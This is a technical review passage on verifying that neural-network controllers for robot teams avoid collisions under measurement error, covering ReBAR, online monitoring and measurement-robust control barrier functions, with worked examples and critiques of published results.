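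In this model, agent i observes oᵢ(x), a fixed function of the environment's state x. The function may omit part of the state, making the observation partial, but the same state always produces the same observation. The uncertainty is in the starting states and in how the environment changes after each action. A proof under partial observation therefore does not automatically cover measurement error.

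The framework can represent measurement error. An analyst can include the error as a variable in the environment's state, let it take any value within ε at each step, and define the observation as the true value plus the error. One error variable per measured coordinate represents a measurement that the agents share, and a separate copy for each agent represents private measurements.

Hosseini and colleagues first propagate bounds through the networks and the environment from step to step. If these bounds are too loose, they use mixed-integer programs, in which the bounds already fix some ReLUs as active or inactive. Requirements with a time limit are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether they hold. Requirements without one are undecidable in general, but a proof is sometimes possible. One technique is to find a set of states that satisfies the requirement and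 that the system never leaves. This technique was used to prove that a network with two recurrent layers (layers with memory) of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. The proof uses a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

On a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, the paper's method took 396 to 553 seconds for a ten-step check, about four times faster than the best earlier method, which took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds. The order-of-magnitude speed-up the paper claims holds against that method only for some of the shorter checks.

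The multi-agent test had two or four agents that were meant to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent had two recurrent layers of eight neurons and read the exact positions of all agents and landmarks. The test checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps coming back to one. Time limits ran up to nine steps, and computation time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

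The paper reports that the formula for staying at a landmark holds and the one for returning fails. These results cannot both be right, because with the time limits used, an agent that stays also satisfies the requirement to return. The labels may have been swapped. The test still shows that the method runs on small teams, but its results for these agents need checking.

### Graph networks and other recent work

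Graph neural networks suit distributed control because each agent combines its own data with messages from its neighbours, and the same network can work for teams of different sizes. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) trains such controllers for five agents moving on a plane. Each agent receives the state and goal of every agent within a communication radius, so its neighbours change as the team moves.

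If the agents determine their neighbours from measured positions, an error can add or remove links in the graph. With a radius of 5 metres, a neighbour at 4.9 metres disappears from the input if its measured distance is 5.1 metres. A small box around the neighbour's position does not describe this sudden change, so a verifier would have to check every graph that the error bound allows. Four uncertain links give 16 graphs. In the published set-up, the agents receive their neighbours' exact states.

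Formal verification of graph neural networks has advanced further for tasks other than control. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks that predict the voltages in a power grid. The nodes of the graph are buses, where generators, loads and lines meet. The networks only make predictions, so there is no feedback loop.

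The method saves work because information travels only one link per layer. In a three-layer network, the prediction for one bus depends only on buses within three links, typically 15 to 35 of the 118 in the largest test grid. A controller would lose much of this advantage over time, because the set of relevant agents can extend three links further at every step.

Tumlin and colleagues proved that, with errors of 0.01 in the scaled power inputs, 82.7% of the predicted voltages stayed within their limits on a 24-bus grid and 76.8% did on a 118-bus grid. On the smaller grid, the proven share fell to 2.2% with errors of 0.05. Adding errors of 0.01 in the properties of the power lines reduced the share by at most 0.2 percentage points.

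These percentages may cover fewer errors than the paper's definition suggests. The definition allows a separate error at every bus, but the paper's description of the input set has only one coefficient for each type of input, so all the active-power inputs would rise or fall together. With two types of input, the 118-bus grid would have 2 independent errors instead of 236. If the software follows the description, the results cover only an offset common to all buses, and separate errors would probably lower the percentages. This is more restrictive than assuming shared measurements, where all controllers read the same values but each value may have a different error.

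Most other recent work on learned teams tests them or trains them to be more robust. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests small errors for all agents separately from larger errors for a single agent. A verifier should also separate these cases. A small error bound ε for every agent excludes the case of one badly faulty sensor, and raising ε for every agent to cover that case also includes the much harsher one in which all sensors fail together. To cover a single faulty sensor among ten agents, an analyst can run the verification ten times, giving a different agent the large bound each time.

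*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes earlier work by Zongo and colleagues on small drones that must keep apart. They calculate harmful observation errors for training and derive a theoretical limit on the loss of performance, but this limit does not establish which positions the drones can reach. The certificate in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* concerns whether an agent's action stays the same under small input changes. It applies to a smoothed version of the policy, but the agents run the original one.

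## Verifying that pairs of agents do not collide

A team is safe from collisions if no two of its agents can collide. Dong and colleagues use this fact in ReBAR (Relative Backward Reachability), the method behind the two-robot example in the first section. ReBAR computes the relative positions from which two agents, controlled by given networks that receive imperfect measurements, can collide one step later. A second version, ReBAR-MA, repeats the computation for every pair in a larger team.

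### Why forward sets fail

A convex forward set cannot rule out a collision when agent 2 may pass on either side of agent 1, as with the robot that could pass over or under an obstacle. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it also includes the positions in between, where the agents would collide.

Computing a separate forward set for each agent fails in another way. Suppose two robots approach a crossing, and whichever is closer goes first. Each robot's set includes the crossing because each sometimes goes first, so the two sets overlap even though the robots are never in the crossing together.

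Dong and colleagues tested one such case. They parked one agent at the origin and steered the other with a network from Rober and colleagues' earlier single-agent work, trained to follow a vector field (a map from each position to a direction of travel). They merged the two controllers, as Gates and colleagues do, and computed convex forward sets with mixed-integer programs. These sets overlapped the parked agent, although the moving agent never hit it in simulation. Tighter bounds on the network would not have helped, because the programs already represented it exactly. ReBAR proved that the same two agents would not collide.

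This single scenario shows that the problem occurs, but not how often. Splitting the starting set might have made the forward method work.

### Working in relative positions

For pairs of agents, ReBAR runs its backward computation on the relative position p, which is agent 2's position minus agent 1's. Two moving agents can collide anywhere on the floor, unlike an agent and a parked obstacle, so the same computation in floor coordinates would mark almost every position of agent 1 as unsafe.

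Two discs of radius 0.5 collide when their centres are within 1 of each other. For the collision set C, Dong and colleagues use a square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1. This choice is sound because the square contains every true collision, but it also includes some near misses, in which the centres are up to 1.41 apart.

Relative coordinates are common in two-vehicle problems. *HJRNO* (2025) uses a standard example, Air3D, in which an evader and a pursuer move at the same constant speed. The problem depends only on the pursuer's position and heading relative to the evader, so three coordinates replace six. As in ReBAR, the unsafe set consists of collisions. The backward computation for Air3D finds the states from which the pursuer can force a collision however well the evader steers, whereas ReBAR analyses two fixed networks.

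In an earlier backward analysis, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied a single learned controller whose networks advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. ReBAR allows for measurement error and a second learned controller.

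Relative position leaves out more information in ReBAR than in Air3D, because ReBAR's networks take positions on the floor as input and steer towards fixed goals. The same relative position may therefore be safe in one corner of the floor and dangerous where the agents' paths cross. ReBAR marks a relative position as unsafe if it is unsafe anywhere in the analysed region, which keeps the method sound but makes it conservative.

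### The optimisation for one side

ReBAR encloses the unsafe relative positions in a polygon and finds each side by solving one optimisation problem. The analyst picks a direction *a*, such as (1, 0) for the horizontal coordinate, and solves:

minimise a · p(t)

subject to

X(t) in 𝒳

Y(t) = X(t) + E, with −ε ≤ E ≤ ε

u₁ = π₁(Y(t)) and u₂ = π₂(Y(t))

xᵢ(t+1) = Aᵢxᵢ(t) + Bᵢuᵢ + cᵢ, for i = 1 and 2

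p(t+1) in C

Here X contains the true states of all the agents, Y their measured states and E the errors. The set 𝒳 contains the states that the analysis covers. The solver optimizes over the states and errors together to find the most extreme relative position in the chosen direction that still leads to a collision. If the minimum is b, every unsafe relative position satisfies a · p ≥ b. Repeating this for other directions gives more half-planes, and their intersection is a convex polygon that contains the relative backprojection set.

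Everything in the problem is linear except the ReLUs. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the standard encoding adds an output s and a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

s ≥ 0

s ≥ z

s ≤ h · d

s ≤ z − l · (1 − d)

When d is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force s to equal z. When d is 0, the first and third force s to be zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with one variable d for each undecided neuron in the two networks. As in the single-robot case, the limits l and h must allow for every reading within the error bound, or the program can miss collisions.

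If the solver runs out of time, the best arrangement it has found may not be the most extreme one, so using it could cut unsafe positions out of the polygon. Solvers also report a lower bound on the minimum, which is safe to use instead.

The case of two robots in a corridor can be solved by hand. Robot 2 is parked, and p is the true gap from robot 1 to robot 2. The robots collide when p is between −1 and 1. At each step, robot 1 covers half the amount by which the measured gap exceeds a stopping distance m, and it stays still if the measured gap is smaller than m. Each robot's measured position is off by at most ε, so the measured gap is off by at most 2ε.

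With m = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, a robot at a true gap of 1.5 may read 2.5. It then moves 0.5 and ends at a gap of exactly 1, which counts as a collision. Minimising p gives −1, and minimising −p gives −1.5, so the unsafe gaps run from −1 to 1.5. Other choices give:

| Stopping distance m | Error in each position | Unsafe gaps | Inside the collision set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | no |
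| 1.5 | 0.25 | −1 to 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | yes |

Robot 1 is safe if its stopping distance is at least 1 + 2ε. A program that left out the measurement error would wrongly pass the first row.

### The safety test and its proof

Dong and colleagues call a pair verified safe if agents that are not in collision now will not be in collision at any later time step. They prove that this holds if the computed polygon lies inside C. The proof is by induction:

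1. At the start, p(0) is outside C.
2. The polygon lies inside C, so p(0) is also outside the polygon.
3. The polygon contains every relative position that can lead to a collision in one step, so p(1) is outside C.
4. The same argument applies from p(1) to p(2), and so on.

The program allows every error up to ε, so the result holds for any sequence of errors within that bound. For a square collision set, the test needs only four programs, one for each side of the square. Extra directions make the polygon tighter, which helps when an agent later uses it to check a particular state.

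Learned controllers have difficulty passing this test because two robots that are almost touching must not move even slightly closer. The two networks from the first section copy their rule with a mean squared error of 0.001, so their commands are typically off by about 0.03. An error this large could push a nearly touching pair into the collision square, even with perfect sensors.

The same induction works for any set S that contains C. If every relative position that can lead into S is already in S, agents that start outside S never collide. Choosing an S larger than C leaves room for small mistakes near the edge of C, but the guarantee covers fewer starting positions. The paper does not test this variant.

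### Going back several steps

Like the single-agent methods, ReBAR goes back several steps by using the polygon it has just computed as the new collision set. In the first row of the corridor table, the largest unsafe gap is 1.5 one step before the collision, 2.5 two steps before and 4.5 three steps before. These values are exact. If the measured gap is always 1 too large, the robot goes from a gap of 4.5 to 2.5, then 1.5, then 1.

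In two dimensions, the recursion's overestimate of the unsafe states grows at every step, partly because each set is expanded to a convex polygon and partly because the agents' positions on the floor are dropped. For example, suppose a relative position is dangerous only near the goals. At the next step back, the program also marks agents in a far corner as unsafe if they can move into that relative position, even though they would still be far from the goals when they reached it.

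Relative position also leaves out velocity. Two vehicles 3 units apart may be safe if they are moving away from each other and unsafe if they are approaching each other quickly, but their relative position is the same in both cases. ReBAR allows any velocity in the analysed region, so it marks the position as unsafe. Adding the relative velocity as two more coordinates would separate these cases, but the sets would then have four dimensions and need more sides.

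### More than two agents

For n agents, ReBAR-MA solves the problem for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair passes the test, the induction applies to all of them at once, and no two agents collide.

Each pair's networks may depend on the positions of the whole team, so the program includes the other agents' states as inputs. It omits their controllers, which avoids adding their neurons to the problem but means that these agents may be anywhere in the analysed region. This is conservative because the program covers arrangements that their controllers would never produce, including ones in which these agents already overlap.

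Gates and colleagues split the problem differently, giving each agent its own set of possible states. Two of these sets can overlap at a crossing even if the agents never meet. A pair program contains both controllers and both positions, so it tracks which agent crosses first.

### The pair that imitates Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles

The main experiment uses networks trained on Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, or RVO, which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha published in 2008. A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would cause a collision if the other robot kept its current velocity. If each robot swerves far enough to avoid the collision on its own, both soon find their original courses clear again and turn back, and they may sway from side to side. Under RVO, each robot makes half the change and relies on the other to make the rest.

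For example, two robots of radius 0.5 approach head-on from 10 apart, each at speed 1. Their centers would meet in 5 seconds and must pass at least 1 apart, so the robots need a relative sideways speed of about 0.2. Each robot contributes 0.1. The rule depends on both robots having correct positions and velocities, and on both contributing their share of the sideways speed.

Dong and colleagues sampled the training positions from a 10-by-10 square and gave the agents goals at (9, 5) and (5, 9). Each velocity component lies between −1 and 1, so each coordinate of the relative position can change by up to 2 per step. If the networks could output anything, all relative positions in a square of half-width 3 would be unsafe, but ReBAR computed a much smaller unsafe region.

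The computation took 11.2 seconds on average over ten runs on a desktop computer. The polygon extended outside the collision set, so the pair was not verified safe. Some of the 2 million simulations that started outside the collision set ended in a collision, so no sound method could have certified the pair as safe under these errors.

The simulations could not cover the whole problem. The four position coordinates and their four errors alone make eight dimensions, so 2 million points amount to only about six values per dimension. Simulations this sparse can easily miss rare combinations, such as four errors that are all close to their worst values.

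The cause of the unsafe region is less clear. Dong and colleagues describe the controller as faulty despite its low training error. But the allowed position error of 0.5 per agent lets the measured relative position be off by 1 in each coordinate, which is as large as the half-width of the collision set. RVO itself might fail with errors that large. The paper does not include a run with exact readings, which would take only seconds and would help separate failures caused by the network from those caused by the sensors.

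In a second test, the networks controlled acceleration instead of velocity, which makes each agent a double integrator. Each acceleration component was limited to between -2 and 2. The computation took 9.7 seconds, so the extra dynamics did not slow it down. The paper gives no sets for this pair and does not report whether it passed, so the test is evidence only about computation time.

### Ten agents and 45 pairs

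The scaling test used larger networks, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, so each pair of agents had 80 neurons. The networks imitated the vector-field policy from the static-agent test, and each position could be off by 0.5. The last column is the time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs.

| Agents | Pairs | Seconds per pair | Total if run in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 201.50 | 3 minutes |
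| 4 | 6 | 217.77 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 15 | 265.23 | 66 minutes |
| 8 | 28 | 251.47 | 117 minutes |
| 10 | 45 | 321.68 | 4 hours |

The time per pair grew by only about 60% between two and ten agents, because each program still contains two controllers. Most of the growth in total time comes from the number of pairs. With enough computers to run all 45 pairs at once, the ten-agent analysis would take a little over five minutes. Going back five steps would take about five times as long, or about 20 hours if the pairs were run one after another.

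The agents were not trained to avoid each other, so the test was unlikely to produce a safety certificate. The unsafe regions that ReBAR-MA computed enclosed the collisions found by sampling. The test is good evidence that the method can handle ten small networks, but it does not show that ten agents can be certified as safe.

The only pair reported as verified safe in the experiments is the moving agent and the parked one. Dong and colleagues do not give the measurement error used in that test, and they acknowledge that an earlier single-agent method could also certify the pair by treating the parked agent as an obstacle. The paper proves that ReBAR is sound for two moving, learned agents, but its experiments do not report any such pair as verified safe. For the RVO pair, the abstract's claim to verify collision-free behaviour applies only to particular states, which the agents can check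 during operation.

### Agents that leave the analysed region

The program searches only states in the region 𝒳, so each step of the induction assumes that the agents are still in 𝒳. Dong and colleagues state this assumption in their proof but do not verify it in the paper.

If 𝒳 is the 10-by-10 square used for training, an agent at 9.8 that moves right at full speed ends at 10.8, outside the square. From then on, the proof does not apply. The network's behaviour is also less predictable because it had no training examples there.

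A guarantee over a limited number of steps has the same problem. A five-step guarantee requires the agents to be inside the region at the start of each step. An agent at full speed can move 4 units in any coordinate during the first four steps, so without further checks the guarantee covers only agents that start in the central 2-by-2 square.

The same kind of program can check the assumption. Instead of requiring a collision, the analyst maximises and minimises each agent's position coordinates after one step, over all states and errors. Two agents on a floor need eight such programs. If every answer lies inside the square, the agents can never leave it. (Velocities need the same check when they are part of the state and the network controls only acceleration.)

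The paper's definitions require both the true and the measured state to lie in 𝒳. But an agent inside the region at 9.8 can produce a reading of 10.2, which is outside it, and a program that enforced this restriction would exclude that reading. The network's input should therefore be allowed to extend beyond the region by up to ε.

### One measurement for both networks

Both networks in ReBAR take the same vector Y as input, so the proof covers only measurements that the agents share. Replacing Y with X + E₁ in the first network and X + E₂ in the second is an easy way to give each agent its own errors. This adds no binary variables, because the two networks already have separate neurons, but letting the errors differ may enlarge the unsafe set and slow the solver. The extension does not cover agents that see only some of their neighbours, because the inputs to their networks can change from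 one step to the next.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, train agents that each observe their own location and those of their neighbours. Alongside each controller, they train a control barrier function, which is meant to be positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. If the function meets this condition and its value never falls too fast as the system moves, the agent stays safe.

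Their verification covers only part of this argument. The tool Marabou checks that the function has the right sign in three regions, but not how the value changes as the agents move. It also checks a smaller copy of the network instead of the original. Any failures it finds go back into training, which probably improves the controller, but the result is not a proof about the closed loop. The observations in their model are exact, and the noise affects the agents' velocities.

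Zhang and colleagues also add a safety margin, based on the probability β that an agent takes the worst possible action. They multiply these probabilities from step to step, which assumes that the mistakes are independent. With β = 0.1, the probability that both agents take the worst action at three steps is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But if one persistent sensor error causes all six mistakes, the probability could be close to 0.1.

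### Collisions between time steps

ReBAR checks positions only at the ends of time steps. Suppose the relative position moves in a straight line from (−1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1). Both points are outside the collision square, and the move is well within the speed limits. But halfway through the step, the relative position is (−0.55, 0.55), and the centres are 0.78 apart. Discs of radius 0.5 would overlap for about 80% of the step.

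A faster move can bring the robots even closer together between time steps. If their relative position goes from (−1.01, −0.95) to (0.95, 1.01) in one step, their centres pass within 0.05 of each other, so the robots would collide. The move still counts as "verified safe" because the definition covers only whole time steps. The proof for the parked agent has the same gap.

Enlarging the collision set accounts for collisions between time steps. If the relative position moves in a straight line by at most 2 in each coordinate per step, any move that crosses the collision square must start or end within 1 of it. Checking a square of half-width 2 instead of 1 at each step therefore catches every such crossing. In general, the margin is half the largest relative move in one step, so shorter steps reduce it. With steps a tenth as long at the same speeds, the margin would be 0.1.

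The analyst can also keep the original time step and test intermediate points within it. At a fixed fraction s of the step, the relative position is p(t) + s · (p(t+1) − p(t)), which is still linear in the unknowns. Testing ten evenly spaced fractions reduces the margin to 0.1 but requires ten times as many programs.

For agents that control acceleration, the path between steps is curved. With relative accelerations of up to 4 in each coordinate, as in the double-integrator test, it can bend up to 0.5 away from the straight line. The margin has to include this deviation as well.

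Other methods compute the continuous motion directly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability*, discussed earlier, covers every moment of a control interval by adding the network's command to the state as a value that stays fixed until the next update. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) assumes that the controller updates continuously. It approximates the network with a linear model in each small region and adds a margin for the approximation error. This suits a very fast controller, but a network that updates ten times a second behaves differently from one that reacts instantly.

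A controller can also account for the time between updates when it chooses a command. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a Taylor expansion to bound how much a safety function can change before the next update. The controller picks a command that keeps the function within its safe range for that whole interval. This design prevents violations between updates, but it does not verify an existing network.

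### Later work

No direct extension of ReBAR seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several newer methods remove one or two of its limits, but most do not cover measurement error in a pair of learned controllers.

ReBAR requires linear dynamics and piecewise-linear networks. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *The FABRIC Strategy* compute backward sets for nonlinear dynamics. In principle, an analyst could treat two cars as one system with a combined state and use the collision set as its unsafe region. That would double the number of coordinates, and the published methods would still need separate error variables for the networks' readings.

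*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) argues that mixed-integer programs do not scale to large networks and restrict which activation functions a controller can use. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, instead puts linear bounds around both the dynamics and the network. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits a neuron into its on and off cases or divides the range of a state coordinate, and it processes many of these cases at once on a GPU. This could help with the larger pairs, which have 80 neurons each. However, CLIPPER computes forward in time, and it models error in the motion but assumes that the network reads the exact state.

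The number of pairs is a separate limit. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers together with certificates that depend on each agent's current neighbours. When two systems contain parts with the same structure, the method transfers controllers and certificates from one to the other instead of training new ones. Its guarantees allow for errors in the motion model, which is a different assumption from errors in the state measurements. The method also requires training the controllers with the certificates, whereas ReBAR can analyse networks that are already trained.

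Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, remove two other limits, the shared measurement and the unchecked time between steps. Each drone starts from its own position estimate, adds a margin for GPS error and computes a box containing its motion over the next few seconds. It broadcasts this box, and the other drones check whether it overlaps theirs. If two boxes do not overlap, the drones cannot collide during the period both boxes cover, as long as the motion model and the error margin hold.

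The boxes can cause false alarms because each one covers the whole period. If one drone flies through a crossing in the first second and another in the fourth, their boxes overlap even though the drones are never close. Phillips and colleagues also leave the controller out of the calculation. Their simplified model extrapolates each drone's current motion, so a drone could leave its box if the network suddenly changed its course. ReBAR includes the network's response but checks only the end of each time step.

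## Checking safety in operation from noisy estimates

A pair of agents that fails the offline test may still be safe in most of the positions it visits. Agents controlled by the networks that imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, for example, can collide from some relative positions but not from others. A monitor that runs alongside the controllers can check at every step whether the agents might be in a dangerous position.

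Measurement error affects both the controllers and the monitor. The controllers may receive inaccurate measurements of the state, so the unsafe set must include positions from which such an error leads to a collision. The monitor also has only an estimate, so it must check every position consistent with that estimate.

The two robots in the corridor show what happens if an engineer allows for only one of these errors. Suppose the stopping distance is 1.5 and the measured gap can be off by up to 1. The true gap is 1.4, but both robot 1 and the monitor read 2.4. Robot 1 moves 0.45, half of the reading's excess over 1.5. This reduces the true gap to 0.95, which is a collision.

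| Where the engineer allows for error | Unsafe gaps | Gaps the monitor checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only in the unsafe set | −1 to 1.5 | 2.4 | wrongly cleared |
| Only in the monitor's check | −1 to 1 | 1.4 to 3.4 | wrongly cleared |
| In both | −1 to 1.5 | 1.4 to 3.4 | alarm |

### The online linear program

Dong and colleagues run this check with the polygon of unsafe relative positions that ReBAR computes in advance. At each step, a solver looks for a relative position p that satisfies every constraint in this program:

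minimise 0

subject to

X(t) in 𝒳

p(t) is consistent with the estimates

p(t) in the unsafe polygon

The objective is zero because it only matters whether a solution exists. If none exists, the agents cannot be in collision at the next step, since the polygon contains every relative position that could lead to a collision. The program contains no networks, so it is linear and small.

When the estimates are boxes, the range of relative positions can be found by hand. The smallest horizontal coordinate of p is agent 2's smallest minus agent 1's largest, and the largest is agent 2's largest minus agent 1's smallest. The vertical coordinate works the same way. The paper gives two cases:

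| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Relative position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [4, 6] × [4.5, 5.5] | [7.5, 9] × [3.5, 4.5] | [1.5, 5] × [−2, 0] | alarm |
| [3, 4] × [3, 4] | [0.5, 1.5] × [4, 5] | [−3.5, −1.5] × [0, 2] | clear |

The alarm was justified, because some simulations from those boxes ended in collisions. None did in the cleared case. Clearing it required ReBAR's analysis of the networks as well as the speed limits, because agents at a relative position of (−1.5, 0) could collide in one step if their networks gave the wrong commands.

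The unsafe polygon allows for reading errors of up to 0.5. In the cleared case, each coordinate's range is 1 wide, which matches that bound. In the alarm case, agent 1's horizontal range is 2 wide, so the monitor's estimate must be less accurate than the readings the polygon allows for. If the controllers' readings were that inaccurate too, the polygon would be too small, and a clearance based on it would be invalid.

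Each check took 1.4 milliseconds on average. With up to ten agents, the average ranged from 1.31 to 1.60 milliseconds per pair, so checking all 45 pairs among ten agents in sequence would take about 72 milliseconds. That is fast enough for controllers that update ten times a second, but not for those that update a hundred times a second.

A program also has no solution when the estimates place an agent outside the analysed region 𝒳, because no state then satisfies all the constraints. A monitor that reports safety whenever there is no solution would do so here without justification, so it should first check that the estimates lie inside 𝒳.

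A monitor that receives exactly the same readings as the controllers can use a simpler check. It runs the networks on those readings, adds the resulting moves to the boxes of possible positions, and checks for a collision. For a single step, whenever this check raises an alarm, the linear program would too. The precomputed polygon is more useful when the monitor has its own sensors, or when it has to look several steps ahead and future readings are unknown.

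### Fallback actions

An alarm is useful only if the agents can take a safer action, and ReBAR does not supply one. For robots that control their velocity directly, the simplest fallback is to stop. In the alarm case above, every possible relative position is outside the collision square, so the robots stay apart if both stop. If only one stops, the polygon no longer applies, because ReBAR computed it for two agents that both follow their networks.

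Vehicles that control acceleration need more warning. Two vehicles that approach each other, each moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, need 2 seconds and a combined 2 metres to stop. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an alarm one step before a collision comes far too late. A better rule is to check, before each network command, that the vehicles could still brake safely after carrying it out. If they could not, they brake immediately, which the previous check has shown to be safe.

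*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to estimated states. Its method predicts where a backup controller would take the system from the current estimate. If the safety margin along that path exceeds an allowance for estimation error, the true state is also safe and at least one safe command exists. This worst-case guarantee covers every error within the assumed bound.

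### When to switch on the lights

A robot can also respond to risk by improving its measurements. Lin and colleagues' rover saves energy by driving in the dark with its headlights off, and they use RoVer-CoRe's value function to calculate how long it can do this before it must switch them on.

The method first computes the set of states that are unsafe even with the lights on and no measurement error. With this as the set to avoid, it then computes, for each starting state, the earliest time at which the growing error could take the rover into the set. That time is the longest the rover can safely drive in the dark from that state.

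Suppose the track robot's error bound starts at zero and grows by 0.05 metres per step in the dark, and the robot must stay at least 0.9 metres from the wall. If it starts 3 metres away, the worst-case readings take it to 1.5, 1.088, 0.947 and then 0.874 metres, so it needs the lights on before the fourth reading. If it starts 6 metres away and its motor moves it at most 2 metres per step, the lights can stay off until just before the fifth reading.

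In simulation, the rule kept the rover safe from starting points that had previously led to collisions. The lights came on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the conventional controller. The guarantee covers the worst case but assumes the lights immediately remove all error. If some error remained, the rover would have to use the shortest safe time among all the states it might be in, and the set of states to avoid would also have to allow for that error.

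### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A safety filter corrects commands continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive only in safe states. Its rate of change is F(x) + G(x)·u, where F is the change without a command and G describes the effect of the command u. The filter picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies

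F(x) + G(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. The function h may fall quickly while it is large, but it cannot fall below zero.

The true state x is unknown in practice. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore apply a stricter condition at the estimate x̂:

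F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

The distance between the estimate and the true state is at most ε, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast F + α(h) and G, respectively, can change with the state. The left side can therefore be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most the value of the right side. If the stricter condition holds at the estimate, the original one holds at the true state for any estimation error up to ε.

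For a robot that controls its velocity and must stay 0.9 metres from a wall, h is the distance to the wall minus 0.9. With α(h) = h, L₁ is 1, and L₂ is 0 because a command has the same effect everywhere. If ε is 0.2, the robot may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second when the measured distance is 1.5 metres, and it must stop approaching when the measured distance is 1.1 metres.

A small obstacle is harder because the safe direction depends on which side of it the robot is on. Suppose the robot must stay 0.25 metres from a point. G then has length 1 and points away from the obstacle, and L₂ is 1/0.25 = 4. If ε is 0.25 or more, the term εL₂‖u‖ grows at least as fast as any benefit from the command. No command then satisfies the condition unless standing still does, and standing still requires an estimated clearance greater than ε.

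In general, some command satisfies the condition if ε is smaller than at least one of ‖G‖/L₂ and (F + α(h))/L₁, though motor limits can rule that command out. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a penalized slack variable, which relaxes the condition so that the solver always returns a command. The filter then no longer guarantees safety.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter did not. The robust filter also kept it safe when a learned model estimated its state from camera images, but the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed. They also estimated L₁ and L₂ from sampled states, which can underestimate them. The runs support the method but do not meet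 all the conditions of its theorem.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the condition with backup sets, which help construct a suitable h. They tested the combined method on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

### Filters that do not need the error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, replace the error term with one that does not contain ε:

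F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖G(x̂)‖²

The engineer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. Without motor limits, a command that satisfies this condition exists whenever an ordinary barrier function exists. The engineer still needs the error bound to work out what the filter guarantees. If the command changes by at most K per unit of error, an error of ε changes it by at most Kε, and the original safe set stays safe as long as Kε is no larger than γ₁.

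For larger errors, the worst-case guarantee covers only an enlarged set. With α(h) = h, the value of h can fall to −(Kε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). If K is 5 and both γ₁ and γ₂ are 1, the filter tolerates errors of up to 0.2 metres. At 0.4 metres, h can fall to −0.25, so a robot could go 0.25 metres into a zone it should avoid.

Raising γ₁ does not always help, because it can also make the commands more sensitive to error, which increases K. In a simulated corridor, high values of γ₁ and γ₂ kept the robot near the middle even when errors were small, and it stopped following its path.

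Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust γ₁ and γ₂ during operation to keep the enlarged set as small as possible. They estimate how much an error could change the command by running the controller on sampled states near the estimate. Their theorem is worst-case, but the samples may miss the largest change, in which case the chosen values may give less protection than calculated.

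Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared these filters with two of their own in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The first, DMR-CBF, uses the worst value of F + α(h) over all possible states but takes G only at the estimate, so it does not need one command that works on both sides of an obstacle. The second, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which they trained further to intervene less.

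The table gives results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state coordinates. Each filter was run 1,000 times with a noise parameter of 0.3. A timeout is a run that stayed safe but did not reach the goal in time.

| Filter | Unsafe runs (%) | Timeouts (%) | Milliseconds per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.59 |
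| γ₁ and γ₂ adjusted during operation | 15.7 | 0 | 0.54 |
| One command safe for every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 45.28 |
| DMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| NMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

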